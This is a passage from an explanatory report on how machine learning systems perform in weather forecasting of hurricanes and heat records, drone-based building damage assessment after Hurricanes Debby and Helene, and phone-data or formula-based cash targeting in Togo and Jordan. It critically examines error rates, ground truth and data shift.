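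Zhang and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. They shifted the forecasts up and down in proportion to their usual variability, which should offset some of the muting, and HRES still had higher precision at the same sensitivity. But they tested only models that produce a single forecast. According to Physics World, they are now testing models that forecast probabilities.

Wessel and colleagues tested two learned weather models on the heat of 2022 and compared them with ECMWF's physical ensemble, a set of 50 runs from slightly different starting conditions. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every run in the physical ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. A routine statistical correction reduced the physical ensemble's figure to between 9% and 16%, although the learned models still gave better probabilities.

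These figures depend heavily on the choice of ground truth. Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against ECMWF's operational analysis, which contained 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 were in both. When scored against ERA5, the learned models no longer led consistently. They came out ahead again when scored against readings from 5,778 weather stations, but about half of the station records were still hotter than any forecast in the learned ensembles.

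The evidence on record heat now favours the learned models, at least for one year. It does not contradict the removed-storm experiment. A July temperature that breaks the record in London is ordinary in many other places, so a model can learn from those places, whereas noTC's training data had no strong tropical cyclones to learn from. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, and that the question remains open for tropical cyclones.

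### The hurricane seasons of 2025 and 2026

The NHC used learned models in its live forecasting for the first time in 2025. Its verification report compares each model's forecasts with the final record of every storm's track and strength. This table gives the average errors in the Atlantic, with distances converted to kilometres. HAFS is a high-resolution physical model that US government scientists built for hurricanes.

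| Hours ahead | Track: DeepMind | Track: NHC official | Track: ECMWF physical | Wind: DeepMind | Wind: NHC official | Wind: HAFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 49 km | 58 km | 70 km | 9.4 knots | 9.3 knots | 10.7 knots |
| 48 | 77 km | 91 km | 121 km | 12.3 knots | 13.1 knots | 15.5 knots |
| 72 | 123 km | 151 km | 190 km | 14.6 knots | 14.6 knots | 16.2 knots |
| 120 | 321 km | 312 km | 323 km | 21.9 knots | 20.4 knots | 21.8 knots |

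Google DeepMind's model forecast storm tracks more accurately than any other model out to three days, and it matched or beat the specialised hurricane model on wind speed except at five days, when the two were almost equally accurate. In the eastern Pacific, its five-day track error was 162 km, against 207 km for the official forecast, but its wind forecasts were less accurate than the official ones at every lead time. These averages include the Atlantic season's three Category 5 hurricanes, the second-highest number on record, but they also include weak tropical depressions, so they are an imperfect measure of skill on the strongest storms.

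DeepMind's model has continued to do well in 2026, with the lowest track errors of any publicly available model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September, according to figures from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). In October, conventional models at first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly forecast a path towards the Florida Panhandle from the start (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026).

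*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes the training that let this model forecast strong winds so well when noTC could not. ERA5 and similar data have grid cells about 28 km wide and understate a cyclone's peak winds, so the DeepMind team trained the model on such data together with a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones that records their actual wind speeds. On forecasts of rapid intensification, the model scored 0.5, compared with just under 0.3 for the leading operational models. The score counts correct forecasts as a share of all cases that were forecast or occurred. Franklin, Cangialosi and Martinez are among the paper's co-authors, so the model's evaluators are not wholly independent of it.

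Alet and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the view that machine learning does badly on extremes. The results do refute the broad form of that view. But five to seven Category 5 storms form in an average year, so the cyclone database contains many of them, and a model with that many strong examples would be expected to succeed, given the removed-storm experiment. The results do not show how the model would handle a storm stronger than any in the database.

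Other learned models have done less well on wind. Chalumeau and colleagues tested FGN, another name for WeatherNext 2, which had no separate training on the cyclone database. It forecast location better than ECMWF's physical ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025. However, its peak winds were too weak, while the physical ensemble's were within 10% of the reference. ECMWF's learned model produced excellent track forecasts that year but had essentially no skill on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The NHC found that ECMWF's main physical model also had little or no intensity skill in the Atlantic, even though it solves the physical equations.

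### Remedies

Developers can make a model train more often on the strongest storms in its data. *DaYu-TC* (2026) describes a regional model whose second stage of training does this. Sun and colleagues point out that such reweighting can improve forecasts of rare events in the data but adds no information about events missing from it.

Synthetic storms could fill that gap. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to its starting conditions that would turn it towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy turned in 2012. The resulting storm had a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Among other uses, they suggest including such storms in training data. But a synthetic storm may be physically wrong in ways that a network then learns. Sun and colleagues therefore prefer storms from physical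 models, with a fast learned model used to pick out the simulations that are heading towards an extreme. Their experiment shows that real strong storms in the training data make a large difference, but not whether simulated ones would do as much.

Hybrid models add physics to the learned model. *3DTCR* (2026) uses what it learned from physical simulations on a 3 km grid to add detail to the storm's core in forecasts from the learned model FuXi. The method strengthened the winds in two storms outside its training region, including Hurricane Milton, but no equally detailed simulations of those storms were available to check the result. Making a network obey physical laws may not be enough by itself. Near the centre of a strong cyclone, FourCastNet violated a basic balance between pressure and wind whether or not it had trained on such storms, so this violation is unlikely to be the main reason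 noTC failed.

Running learned and physical models side by side is the remedy with the best evidence. Alet and colleagues added DeepMind's forecasts to a weighted average of the models the NHC already uses. Track errors fell by 28% on average and wind errors by 6%. For wind, the combination also beat DeepMind's model alone at longer lead times, so the physical models were still improving the forecast. The combination works because the two kinds of model tend to make different errors. Combining several learned models offers less protection. Zhang and colleagues found that theirs tended to miss the same records, possibly because they shared training data.

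Averaging the forecasts of physical and learned models could still understate the strongest storms. If a physical model forecast a Category 5 hurricane and a learned model stopped at Category 3, the average would fall somewhere in between. Forecasters would need to see the two forecasts separately, because a physical model that keeps strengthening a storm after the learned model has stopped may be the only warning that the storm is beyond the range of the learned model's training data.

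## Drone-based damage assessment after Hurricanes Debby and Helene

After a hurricane, emergency managers need to know which buildings it damaged. Drone teams can usually photograph a neighbourhood by the next day, but at recent disasters they delivered 47 to 369 gigabytes of images a day, more than experts on the scene could examine. A group at Texas A&M University built a machine learning system, later named CLARKE, that labels the damage automatically. Florida used it after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025), in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, describe this as the first operational use of such a system on drone images (sUAS stands for small uncrewed aerial systems).

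The Texas A&M group withheld whole disasters from its system's training data, rather than one kind of storm, as researchers did with a weather model in the removed-storm experiment. The group then recorded what went wrong when it used the system in the field.

### From photographs to damage labels

Mapping software stitches a drone's photographs into an orthomosaic, a single image in which every pixel has a latitude and longitude. CLARKE combines this image with building outlines that Microsoft derived from satellite images. A neural network gives each pixel a damage class, and the software adds up the results inside each outline to choose one label for the building.

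The labels come from the Joint Damage Scale, which has five classes. A building with no visible damage is labeled "no damage", one with missing roof tiles "minor damage", and one with a partly collapsed wall or roof "major damage". The other two classes are "destroyed" and "un-classified", which is for outlines with no building inside them.

*CRASAR-U-DROIDs* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2024) describes the training data, 52 orthomosaics from ten US disasters. Response agencies had chosen where the drones flew, so the images show the kind of place responders want to assess. A pool of 130 annotators labelled 21,716 buildings. Reviewers checked their work in two stages, and in the second a committee changed 5.9% of the labels. Slightly more than half the buildings had no damage, and 1,384 were destroyed.

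### Testing on disasters absent from training

The developers assigned each disaster entirely to either the training set or the test set, which makes this a held-out event test. If they had divided the buildings at random, houses from the same street would have ended up in both sets, and a network could have scored well partly because it had been trained on images of that storm's debris and lighting.

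| Training disasters | Buildings | Test disasters | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Ian | 14,326 | Mayfield tornado | 2,036 |
| Hurricane Harvey | 1,336 | Hurricane Michael | 1,145 |
| Hurricane Ida | 1,095 | Hurricane Idalia | 782 |
| Hurricane Laura | 478 | Mussett Bayou wildfire | 129 |
| Kilauea eruption | 385 | | |
| Champlain Towers collapse | 4 | | |
| Total | 17,624 | Total | 4,092 |

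The test is demanding because the training set contains no tornado and no wildfire. But it covers only four disasters, and buildings in the same disaster tend to produce similar errors, so results on its 4,092 buildings predict performance in a new disaster less reliably than results on 4,092 independent buildings would. The chronology is also unrealistic, since a model trained on Hurricane Ian in 2022 is tested on Hurricane Michael in 2018. Manzini and colleagues found no way to divide the ten disasters that also separated the training and test sets in time and still left a valid test.

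They scored the models by macro F1. For a single damage class, F1 combines precision and sensitivity into a number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity).

The F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low. Macro F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores, so "destroyed" counts as much as "no damage" even though it is much rarer. In the earlier example of a town with 1,000 buildings, the system with a 50% threshold has an F1 of 0.64 for damaged buildings and 0.95 for intact ones, which gives a macro F1 of 0.80. A system that never flagged anything would score 0 and 0.95, for a macro F1 of 0.47. The two systems' accuracies are much closer, at 91.4% and 90%.

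The group trained eight models. The best, a network design called Attention U-Net, scored 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. Two of the eight scored slightly below random guessing. The best model learned something about damage that carries over to new disasters, but it still made many errors. Its score is an average, not the percentage of labels that were correct, and an emergency manager can't tell from it whether the typical mistake is to call minor damage major or to miss a collapsed house. The group also chose the best model by its score on this same test, so 0.554 is probably slightly too high, though the runner-up was close behind at 0.531.

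### 415 buildings in 18 minutes

After Debby, the Attention U-Net assessed 222 buildings in Suwannee County, Florida. After Helene, a much stronger storm, it assessed 193 in Lafayette and Taylor counties. Processing all 415 buildings took about 18 minutes, or under three seconds each. Members of the research team ran the model remotely and inspected every output by hand before passing it to emergency managers.

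Most of the delay came before the model ran. *Challenges and Research Directions* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025), a field paper on the two hurricanes, reports that the researchers could not process images until about a day after learning that a team had collected them, because wireless connections were poor and other traffic had priority. The researchers also first delivered their results as map files that few people could open. One emergency operations centre had a single mapping specialist, who was soon overwhelmed, so the researchers added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses.

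The deployments showed that the system was fast and could run during a real response. In the field paper, the researchers measured how much the labels changed when the inputs changed, but they did not measure accuracy, so the deployments produced no score comparable to the 0.554.

### Images too coarse for the model

The orthomosaics in the dataset had resolutions between 1.77 and 12.7 centimetres per pixel, averaging 3.74. After Helene, imagery from the town of Mayo had a resolution of 1.65 cm per pixel, detailed enough to show individual roof tiles. Imagery from Dekle Beach, on the coast, came in at 25.3 cm per pixel, about twice as coarse as the coarsest orthomosaic in the dataset. The drone model was the same in both places, but the field team had shrunk the Dekle Beach image to about 15 megabytes to send it quickly over a weak connection.

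This is a covariate shift that the emergency response caused. A person could still recognise a collapsed house in the smaller image, but the model had never been trained on images like it. The researchers judged the model's outputs invalid and withheld them. After the drone teams had gone home, the researchers obtained the full-resolution image and ran the model again, and 82.6% of the labels differed from those for the smaller image.

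Manual inspection therefore stopped a bad product from reaching emergency managers, but it also left them without an automated assessment of Dekle Beach when they needed one. An automatic check could also have caught the problem, since an orthomosaic's resolution is known before the model runs. As a simple operating limit, software could reject any image whose resolution falls outside the range developers had tested.

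### Outlines in the wrong place

Building outlines drawn from satellite images rarely line up exactly with drone images, because both contain location errors and stitching images together adds more. *Non-Uniform Spatial Alignment Errors in sUAS Imagery From Wide-Area Disasters* (2024) reports that 21,619 outlines were off by an average of 82 pixels, or roughly three metres at the dataset's average resolution. When an outline is shifted off a house, the software counts pixels from the lawn or the neighbour's roof. The size and direction of the error vary within a single image, so moving all the outlines by the same amount does not fix it.

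At Dekle Beach, the researchers corrected 46 building outlines by hand. They then ran the model on the full-resolution image with the original outlines and with the corrected ones, and the labels differed for 18 of the 46 buildings (39.1%). In the field paper, Manzini and colleagues report this figure as disagreement between labels and conclude that misalignment could substantially degrade performance. In the later deployment paper, they write that misalignment reduced performance "by at least 39.1%".

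The 39.1 percentage points are an upper limit on the accuracy lost by using the original outlines, so the measurement does not support the later wording, "at least". The loss was that large only if the corrected outlines gave the right label for all 18 buildings. If they gave the wrong label for some of them, the loss was smaller and could have been zero.

On the held-out test, using uncorrected building outlines lowered the Attention U-Net's macro F1 modestly, from 0.554 to 0.524. At Dekle Beach, however, a responder would have received different advice about 18 of the 46 buildings depending on which version of the outlines the software used. The two results are compatible, because a label can change from one wrong class to another and because 46 buildings in one coastal community may be unusual.

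### New terrain and new kinds of damage

Pennsylvania's emergency management agency asked the group to apply the same model to flooding from the remnants of Debby in Tioga County. The images came from a crewed aircraft at 9 to 11 cm per pixel, within the range of the training data, but the model transferred poorly. Manzini, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment*, think the most likely reason is that the training data came from flat coastal areas and contained no mountains. Inland flooding may also have contributed, and a single deployment is not enough to separate the two effects. The dataset also has no earthquakes, no tsunamis and no images from outside the United States.

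The dataset also had no orthomosaics of undamaged areas, because agencies had sent drones where they expected damage. During training, the developers sampled images so that the five classes appeared about equally often. This helps a network learn the rare classes, but it can also make the network overpredict damage in a lightly hit town, where the base rate of damage is lower than in training.

In a May 2026 exercise, drone teams photographed nine sites in Florida and Missouri, where only 31 of 320 buildings had any damage. The building model labeled 83.4% of the buildings correctly. Manzini and colleagues report this figure as micro F1, which equals accuracy when every building gets exactly one label. They conclude that building assessment is "mature" and should work well in new places.

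The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because a program that labelled every building "no damage" could have scored as much as 90%. The researchers call the exercise a weak test of the model on the damage seen in real disasters. It does show that the model did not obviously fail on mostly undamaged buildings in Missouri, which is useful to know after the problems in Pennsylvania. By then the group had also replaced the Attention U-Net with a vision transformer joined to a component called UperNet. The closest equivalent to this new model in the 2025 comparison scored only 0.372 on the held-out disasters, although the 2026 version may have been trained differently.

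The results for roads were much worse. A separate model labelled 35.3% of the road length as damaged, while the researchers' own inspection suggested about 5%. At one site it marked nearly 80% of the roads as totally damaged. Shadows, dark tar and overhanging trees caused some of the errors, but the most important cause seems to have been misaligned road lines, which led the model to assess the ground beside the road. A rescue team relying on that map would have avoided roads that were open. Manzini and colleagues say the road model is not ready for operational use. A month after their paper, however, the university's news site was still promoting road analysis as a way for crews to plan safer routes (Texas A&M Stories, *Texas A&M disaster-response AI gains national recognition, expanded use among emergency responders*, 2026).

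### When the ground truth is uncertain

All of these scores treat the annotators' labels as correct, but annotators working from overhead images cannot see flooding inside a building. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared drone and satellite labels for 15,814 buildings after Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey to find out how much labels depend on the image source. Both sets used the same building outlines and damage scale, and the people labelling the satellite images never saw the drone images.

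The drone and satellite labels disagreed for 29.02% of the buildings, the lowest of four estimates. Many buildings appeared in more than one satellite image, and for this estimate the researchers chose an image whose label matched the drone label if there was one. When they instead chose the satellite image taken closest in time to the drone's, the figure was 32%. The highest estimate was 36%. Labels from two satellite images of the same building disagreed only 7.4% of the time, so careless labelling is unlikely to explain the disagreement between drone and satellite labels.

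Satellite labels generally showed less damage than drone labels. Of the buildings labeled "minor damage" in the drone images, more were labeled "no damage" than "minor damage" in the satellite images. The number of buildings labeled as destroyed was similar in both. A satellite pixel covers 30 to 64 cm, so missing tiles can easily be invisible while a flattened house is still obvious. This suggests that the drone labels are usually more accurate, but the researchers had no ground inspections to confirm it.

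Even without inspections, the differences between labels set a minimum for the error rates. If each building has one correct class, at least one label must be wrong wherever the two differ. The two sources' error rates must therefore add up to at least 29.02%, so at least one source is wrong about 14.5% or more of the buildings. Both could be wrong about many other buildings.

The same reasoning limits what a test score can mean. Let *m* be the share of buildings on which a model disagrees with the test labels, and *e* the share on which the test labels are wrong. The model's true error rate then lies between

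|*m* − *e*| and *m* + *e*.

If a model disagrees with the labels on 20% of buildings, and 10% of the labels are wrong, its true error rate could be between 10% and 30%. A perfect score would show only that the model matches the annotators' labels, including the wrong ones.

Manzini and colleagues go further and question the value of a 10% improvement in a model's score, because it is smaller than the 29.02% disagreement between drone and satellite labels. This overstates the problem, since the error rate of the drone labels alone may be much lower. Random labelling errors also tend to lower the scores of two competing models by similar amounts, so the better model usually still ranks higher. Systematic errors are more dangerous, because if annotators regularly miss water damage, a model that misses it too will score better than one that correctly infers it from mud around the house.

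After Hurricane Laura struck Lake Charles, Louisiana, in 2020, agencies used drone images there instead of ground inspections. People mislabelled damage in the images, which led to the demolition of repairable houses. The agencies then gave up virtual inspections, according to a National Academies report that Manzini and colleagues cite. No AI was involved, but a model trained on such labels would learn to repeat the errors.

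Comparisons with ground inspections are still scarce. The largest one identified in the audit covered 830 buildings after a tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi, and classified them only as damaged or undamaged. Carnegie Mellon University reports that the audit team is now comparing drone data from Hurricane Ian with assessments by the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Even good inspection records may not make ideal training labels, because inspectors can see things that do not appear in the images, and no model could learn to recognize those things from the images alone.

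### One question about accuracy

The group formally trained 91 practitioners from 57 agencies to use the system. The course covered the system's limits and which way it tended to err. Only one of the practitioners' questions was about how well the model had scored. They mostly wanted to know whether the outputs would fit their existing procedures and resemble the products they already used. Of the 21 who answered a survey afterwards, nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season, eleven said maybe and one said no.

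This surprised Manzini and colleagues. They took it as a sign that researchers measure the wrong things, since practitioners care about making faster and better decisions. They call for new metrics that reflect this. An article from Harvard Kennedy School about their work also disputes the idea that AI must be highly accurate to help emergency managers.

A rough map that is ready today can help a manager decide which streets to visit first, and the visit will correct many of its mistakes. The same map would be a very poor basis for deciding which houses to demolish. Whether a tool improves decisions still depends partly on how often it is wrong, and on which buildings. The lack of questions may also mean that practitioners assumed somebody else had checked, or did not know what to ask about a macro F1 of 0.554. With 21 survey responses and no record of the practitioners' reasons, there is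 too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

The 2026 paper gives some reason to worry about the less favourable one. The person who ran the model in the exercise normally had no direct contact with the drone teams or the emergency managers. Manzini and colleagues write that managers expect the products to be correct and would not notice faults. They insist that someone skilled in machine learning must examine every product, and warn that developers who skip this step could be legally liable for negligent misrepresentation.

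Experts who can check the model's output are hard to find in a disaster. In the exercise, uploading the images took about an hour even with the networks intact, while the model took three and a half minutes. Running the model on a laptop beside the drone team would remove most of the upload delay, but it would worsen the shortage by separating the model from the expert who checks it. By November 2026 the group had trained 125 responders from 63 agencies, according to Texas A&M Stories, which lists Debby and Helene as the system's disaster deployments.

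### Detecting unfamiliar images automatically

Software that recognises unfamiliar images could take over part of the expert's work. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested three free software packages for this. They trained networks on one collection of aerial images to classify scenes such as coasts, then tried them on two other collections. One small network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on the less familiar collection. The researchers then checked whether the packages could detect the change in images.

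Some methods test whether a batch of new images differs statistically from the training images. These worked better as the batch grew from 16 to 64 images, and one method detected the shift reliably even with 16. Other methods check each image separately and take at most a few milliseconds, but when set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, they also raised false alarms on 83% to 88% of the familiar ones, so an operator would soon learn to ignore them.

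The slower batch methods seem a reasonable fit for damage assessment. A drone in flight may need an answer within milliseconds to avoid an obstacle, but a damage survey takes hundreds of photographs before anybody needs a label. The 25 orthomosaics from Hurricane Ian came from nearly 28,000 photographs. If a batch method raised an alarm, the operator could send the whole survey to an expert. Some methods offer statistical guarantees for this kind of abstention. However, Almansour and Tonguz used images of ordinary landscapes rather than disasters and ran their tests on a server-grade graphics processor, so performance on a drone or a field laptop remains untested.

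Detectors of this kind could plausibly have flagged the shrunken image from Dekle Beach or the mountains of Pennsylvania. They would probably have missed the misaligned outlines, because the photographs were ordinary and the error was in the map the software laid over them.

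## Choosing who receives emergency cash in Togo and Jordan

An inspector can check a damage label by visiting the house, but poverty is harder to check because many governments have no income records for most of their people. To pay the poorest first, a programme has to rank people by a proxy target, a measurable quantity that a system predicts in place of the one people care about. Even accurate predictions of the proxy lead to bad recommendations if it is a poor guide to need. Togo used phone records to choose who received cash during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Jordan ranks applicants for monthly support using a formula with 57 indicators.

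### From phone records to a poverty score

Togo launched its emergency cash programme, Novissi, in April 2020, when lockdowns stopped many people from working. It paid roughly $10 every two weeks through mobile money. The government had no register of poor households, and its last census, in 2011, had not recorded wealth. The programme first paid about 510,000 people around the capital, Lomé, whose voter registration listed an informal occupation such as hairdresser or taxi driver. Later that year, the government and the charity GiveDirectly extended it to the countryside to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units.

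In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe the method they developed for this expansion. To choose the cantons, they used existing estimates of wealth for every 2.4 km square in Togo. A model trained on household surveys in neighbouring countries had produced these estimates from satellite images.

To rank people within the cantons, the researchers obtained records from Togo's two phone companies of when and where each subscriber made calls, sent texts, used mobile data and transferred money. Software turned these records into roughly 900 to 1,000 statistics per subscriber, such as the number of contacts and the share of calls made at night. They then surveyed 8,915 subscribers by phone and trained a model to predict each one's poverty from the statistics. The model could score anyone who had recently used a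 phone. The budget covered the poorest 29% of those who registered.

Economists usually measure poverty by consumption, the value of what a household eats and uses, but a phone survey was too short to measure it. The researchers therefore trained the model on a proxy means test, a formula that estimates consumption from a few facts about a household's members and possessions. The phone score predicted only this estimate of consumption, and consumption is an imperfect measure of need.

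The phone score predicted the result of a proxy means test, which itself predicted consumption, and each prediction lost information. The phone score had a correlation of 0.41 with the test and so explained about 17% of the variation in its results. The test explained 48% of the variation in consumption across the country, but a version built for rural areas explained only 17% of the variation there. A model that used only the places where people made calls reached a correlation of 0.35, so most of the phone score's predictive power came from location.

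### Two comparisons with different verdicts

An exclusion error occurs when a programme leaves out a poor person, and an inclusion error occurs when it pays someone who is not poor. The exclusion error rate is 1 minus sensitivity, and the inclusion error rate is 1 minus precision. If a programme pays exactly as many people as there are poor people, the two rates are equal, because every payment to someone who is not poor leaves one poor person unpaid. Aiken and colleagues defined the poor as the poorest 29%, to match the budget.

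| Method of selection | Exclusion errors, rural programme | Exclusion errors, simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone score | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Informal workers (Novissi's first rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Index of household assets | 70% | 46% |
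| Ten-question poverty scorecard | no data | 40% |
| Proxy means test | no data | 37% |

The government had been considering paying everyone in the poorest areas. The phone score reduced exclusion errors by between 4% (from 52% to 50%) and 21% (from 67% to 53%) compared with that option. In the national simulation, its exclusion errors were 9% to 35% higher than those of the last three methods, which require a recent register of every household.

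Togo had no such register in 2020 and no time to build one, so the first comparison was the relevant one for its decision. The second can help a country decide whether to build a register before its next crisis. It somewhat overstates how well a register would work, because the researchers built and tested the proxy means test on the same survey, while governments often use formulas and household data that are years old.

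The phone score may have had an advantage in the rural comparison because the researchers trained it on the same test they used as ground truth. To check this, they also used the test as ground truth in the national simulation. Every method then looked more accurate, but the phone score gained little relative to the others.

Novissi's first rule did worse than a lottery at finding the poor. But the government had chosen informal workers because the lockdown had put them out of work, and the table measures poverty rather than lost work. The methods might rank quite differently if they were judged by lost income.

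### People missing from the phone data

These comparisons include only people with phones, since Novissi could not pay anyone else. In a national survey in 2018 and 2019, 71% of rural men and 33% of rural women owned a phone. Households that gave the interviewers no phone number were poorer on average, consuming $1.75 a day compared with $2.56 for those that gave one.

Aiken and colleagues found that the phone score did not wrongly exclude women more often than men. But they tested only households with phone records, so the test could not detect the exclusion of women without phones.

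Even people who owned phones could miss out on the cash. The model could not score about 27% of the SIM cards that people registered, because those cards had made no calls and sent no texts in the preceding months. Some people had probably bought a new card to register. Only about 40% of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. A more accurate model would not have removed any of these obstacles. The same person may have faced several of them, so the percentages cannot simply be multiplied.

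### Jordan's 57 indicators

Jordan launched its Takaful cash programme in 2019 with money from the World Bank. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) describes how the programme selects households. The National Aid Fund, a government agency, first checks basic conditions such as citizenship. A formula then estimates each household's income and wealth from 57 indicators, and the agency enrols the poorest households until it runs out of places. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places. Each place was worth 40 to 136 dinars ($56 to $192) a month.

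The formula is modeled on a proxy means test. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the formula uses machine learning, but this matters little here because the errors the organization describes come from what the indicators measure.

For example, the formula treats high electricity consumption as a sign of wealth, which may be right on average. But poor families may also use more electricity because they have old appliances and badly insulated homes. A 2020 study in Amman found that almost 75% of the low-to-middle-income households surveyed lived in poorly insulated apartments.

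Cars cause similar problems. A car less than five years old disqualifies a household, and an older one lowers its priority. Mariam, who lives in a poor southern village, lost the benefit in 2022 and blames the car her family uses to fetch water when they can afford diesel.

The formula also counts only Jordanian members of a household, and Jordanian women generally cannot pass their citizenship to their children. Hiba, who has a Syrian husband and three children, therefore counts as a household of one. The agency confirmed that the formula is meant to work this way, so better data would not fix the problem.

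The application form led some people to submit false data. Applicants said the website rejected them if they declared expenses above their income, and ten told Human Rights Watch they had changed their figures to avoid this. One father earned 250 dinars a month and listed costs of 460. The agency replied that it allows expenses to exceed income by about 20%, and that it set the limit because many applicants had claimed high expenses and no income.

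The agency also said that only two indicators exclude an applicant on their own: owning a newer car and owning a business worth 3,000 dinars or more. It said about a quarter of recipients own cars. The World Bank called Takaful "amongst the most redistributive and cost-effective poverty reduction programs" in Jordan. According to the government, a simulation by the Bank found that the formula estimates household poverty well.

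A formula can be accurate on average and still be wrong about the families in these accounts. Human Rights Watch conducted 70 interviews, 45 with people who had applied for support, which is enough to identify kinds of error but not to estimate how common they are. Many applicants were guessing why they were rejected, because the agency does not publish the full list of indicators or their weights. Published error rates would help settle the dispute about accuracy, but not the dispute about whether to rank people by poverty at all. Human Rights Watch opposes such ranking and prefers benefits for everyone in a category, such as all children.

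### What appeals can correct

Between January and October 2022, the agency received about 100,000 appeals. It had 107 employees for the whole programme, so even if they had all worked only on appeals, each would have had to handle about 934. In a 2020 survey by the agency and UNICEF, 75% of applicants did not know they could complain about the registration process. The agency reports that it responded to 98% of grievances, but that figure does not show how many decisions it corrected.

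Rejected applicants receive a message that they are "not among the poorest", which gives them no specific fact to dispute. Appeals are most useful when a record is wrong, for example when it lists a car the family has sold. An appeal cannot help Hiba unless the agency changes the rule.

Appeals are also a poor way to measure errors, because people rarely appeal against money they receive by mistake. When the number of places is fixed, a household that wins an appeal takes a place from another household unless the agency has kept some places in reserve.

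### Two rules with the same error rate

Suppose a flood strikes a district of 10,000 households, and 2,000 of them can no longer afford enough food. Of these, 1,200 were already poor, while 800 lost their income in the flood but still own good houses. An aid agency has $200,000, enough to give 2,000 households $100 each. It can rank households by their assets or by how far their spending on phone credit has fallen.

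| Group | Households | Paid under the asset rule | Paid under the phone rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already poor | 1,200 | 900 | 450 |
| Newly poor | 800 | 100 | 550 |
| Not in need | 8,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Each rule reaches 1,000 of the 2,000 households in need, so both have exclusion and inclusion error rates of 50%. But the asset rule misses 700 of the 800 newly poor households, and the phone rule misses 750 of the 1,200 that were already poor, many of which have no phone. Since the error rates are equal, the agency has to choose a rule by deciding whom the money is for.

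The choice of ground truth can hide that decision. If an evaluator counted the 2,000 households with the fewest assets as the ones in need, the asset rule would score perfectly, even though half its payments went to families with enough food.

Better algorithms would not fix the asset rule. Housing, possessions and education barely change when a shock cuts a family's living standards, so any model that relies on them will miss the drop, according to a post on the World Bank's Data Blog. Aiken and colleagues note that the people a disaster hits hardest may not be the poorest, and suggest training a model to find those whose consumption has fallen most.

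### How poverty scores age

Even a formula that measures the right thing becomes less accurate over time. Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023), in *Moving targets*, studied proxy means tests using ten years of survey data from four African countries. With current data, exclusion and inclusion error rates averaged 42.4%, and they rose by 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update. Programmes typically update their data every five to eight years, and after eight years the average error rate would be 56%.

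About three-quarters of this increase came from outdated facts about households, and the rest came from changes in how those facts relate to poverty, a form of concept shift. Retraining a formula on a new sample therefore fixes only the second, smaller part unless the programme also updates its records on households outside the sample. The researchers recommend that most programmes retrain the formula and update all their records every one to three years.

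Jordan draws on databases from 37 government agencies, which should keep its records more current than an occasional survey would. But people sometimes fail to report changes, and agencies can be slow to record them. One man learned after his rejection that government records still listed a car he had transferred 15 days earlier. Outdated records are also dangerous in military targeting, where nobody can appeal in time.

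Price changes can also affect how much help a family needs without changing the indicators. Jordan's fuel and electricity prices rose by about 32% in the year to January 2023. A family that could no longer afford to heat its home would still have had the same home and car.

Phone scores also become less accurate as they age. In Togo, using a model and phone records that were roughly 18 months old reduced precision by 10% to 14%, nearly as much as the phone score had gained over geographic selection. Displacement could reduce accuracy further, although the Togo study did not test this. The model relied heavily on where people made calls, so it might score a family as richer if they lost everything and fled to a richer district.

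*Time Is (Not) Money* (Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert, 2024) tested a 2018 model that predicted wealth from phone records in Haiti on the same 505 people about two years later. The correlation between predicted and actual wealth fell from 0.44 to 0.37. However, a model trained on the newer data did worse, at 0.32, so the first model's age may not explain the fall. Phone records may have become less informative about wealth, partly because people had moved to apps such as WhatsApp, whose calls and messages do not appear in the phone company's records.

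### Is an imperfect score better than the alternatives?

Supporters of these scores argue that the realistic alternatives in an emergency are a slow survey, payments to a whole region or a list drawn up by local politicians. Finance ministries often like proxy means tests because a formula seems to leave less room for patronage. In an August 2025 article on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, Maria Haas, who studies data protection at Maastricht University, agrees that humanitarian organisations should weigh an AI system's risks against those of the methods it would replace.

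The evidence for speed is good. Togo surveyed phone users in September 2020 and began the rural expansion in November.

The argument from cost depends on the size of the payments. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) models a hypothetical programme in Ethiopia in which surveying a household costs $13 and a transfer is $100. At those prices, surveying all 10,000 households in the flooded district would use $130,000 of the $200,000 and leave $70,000, enough to pay 700 households. Even if the survey made no mistakes, the payments would reach fewer households in need than the 1,000 reached using either score, assuming the scores cost almost nothing.

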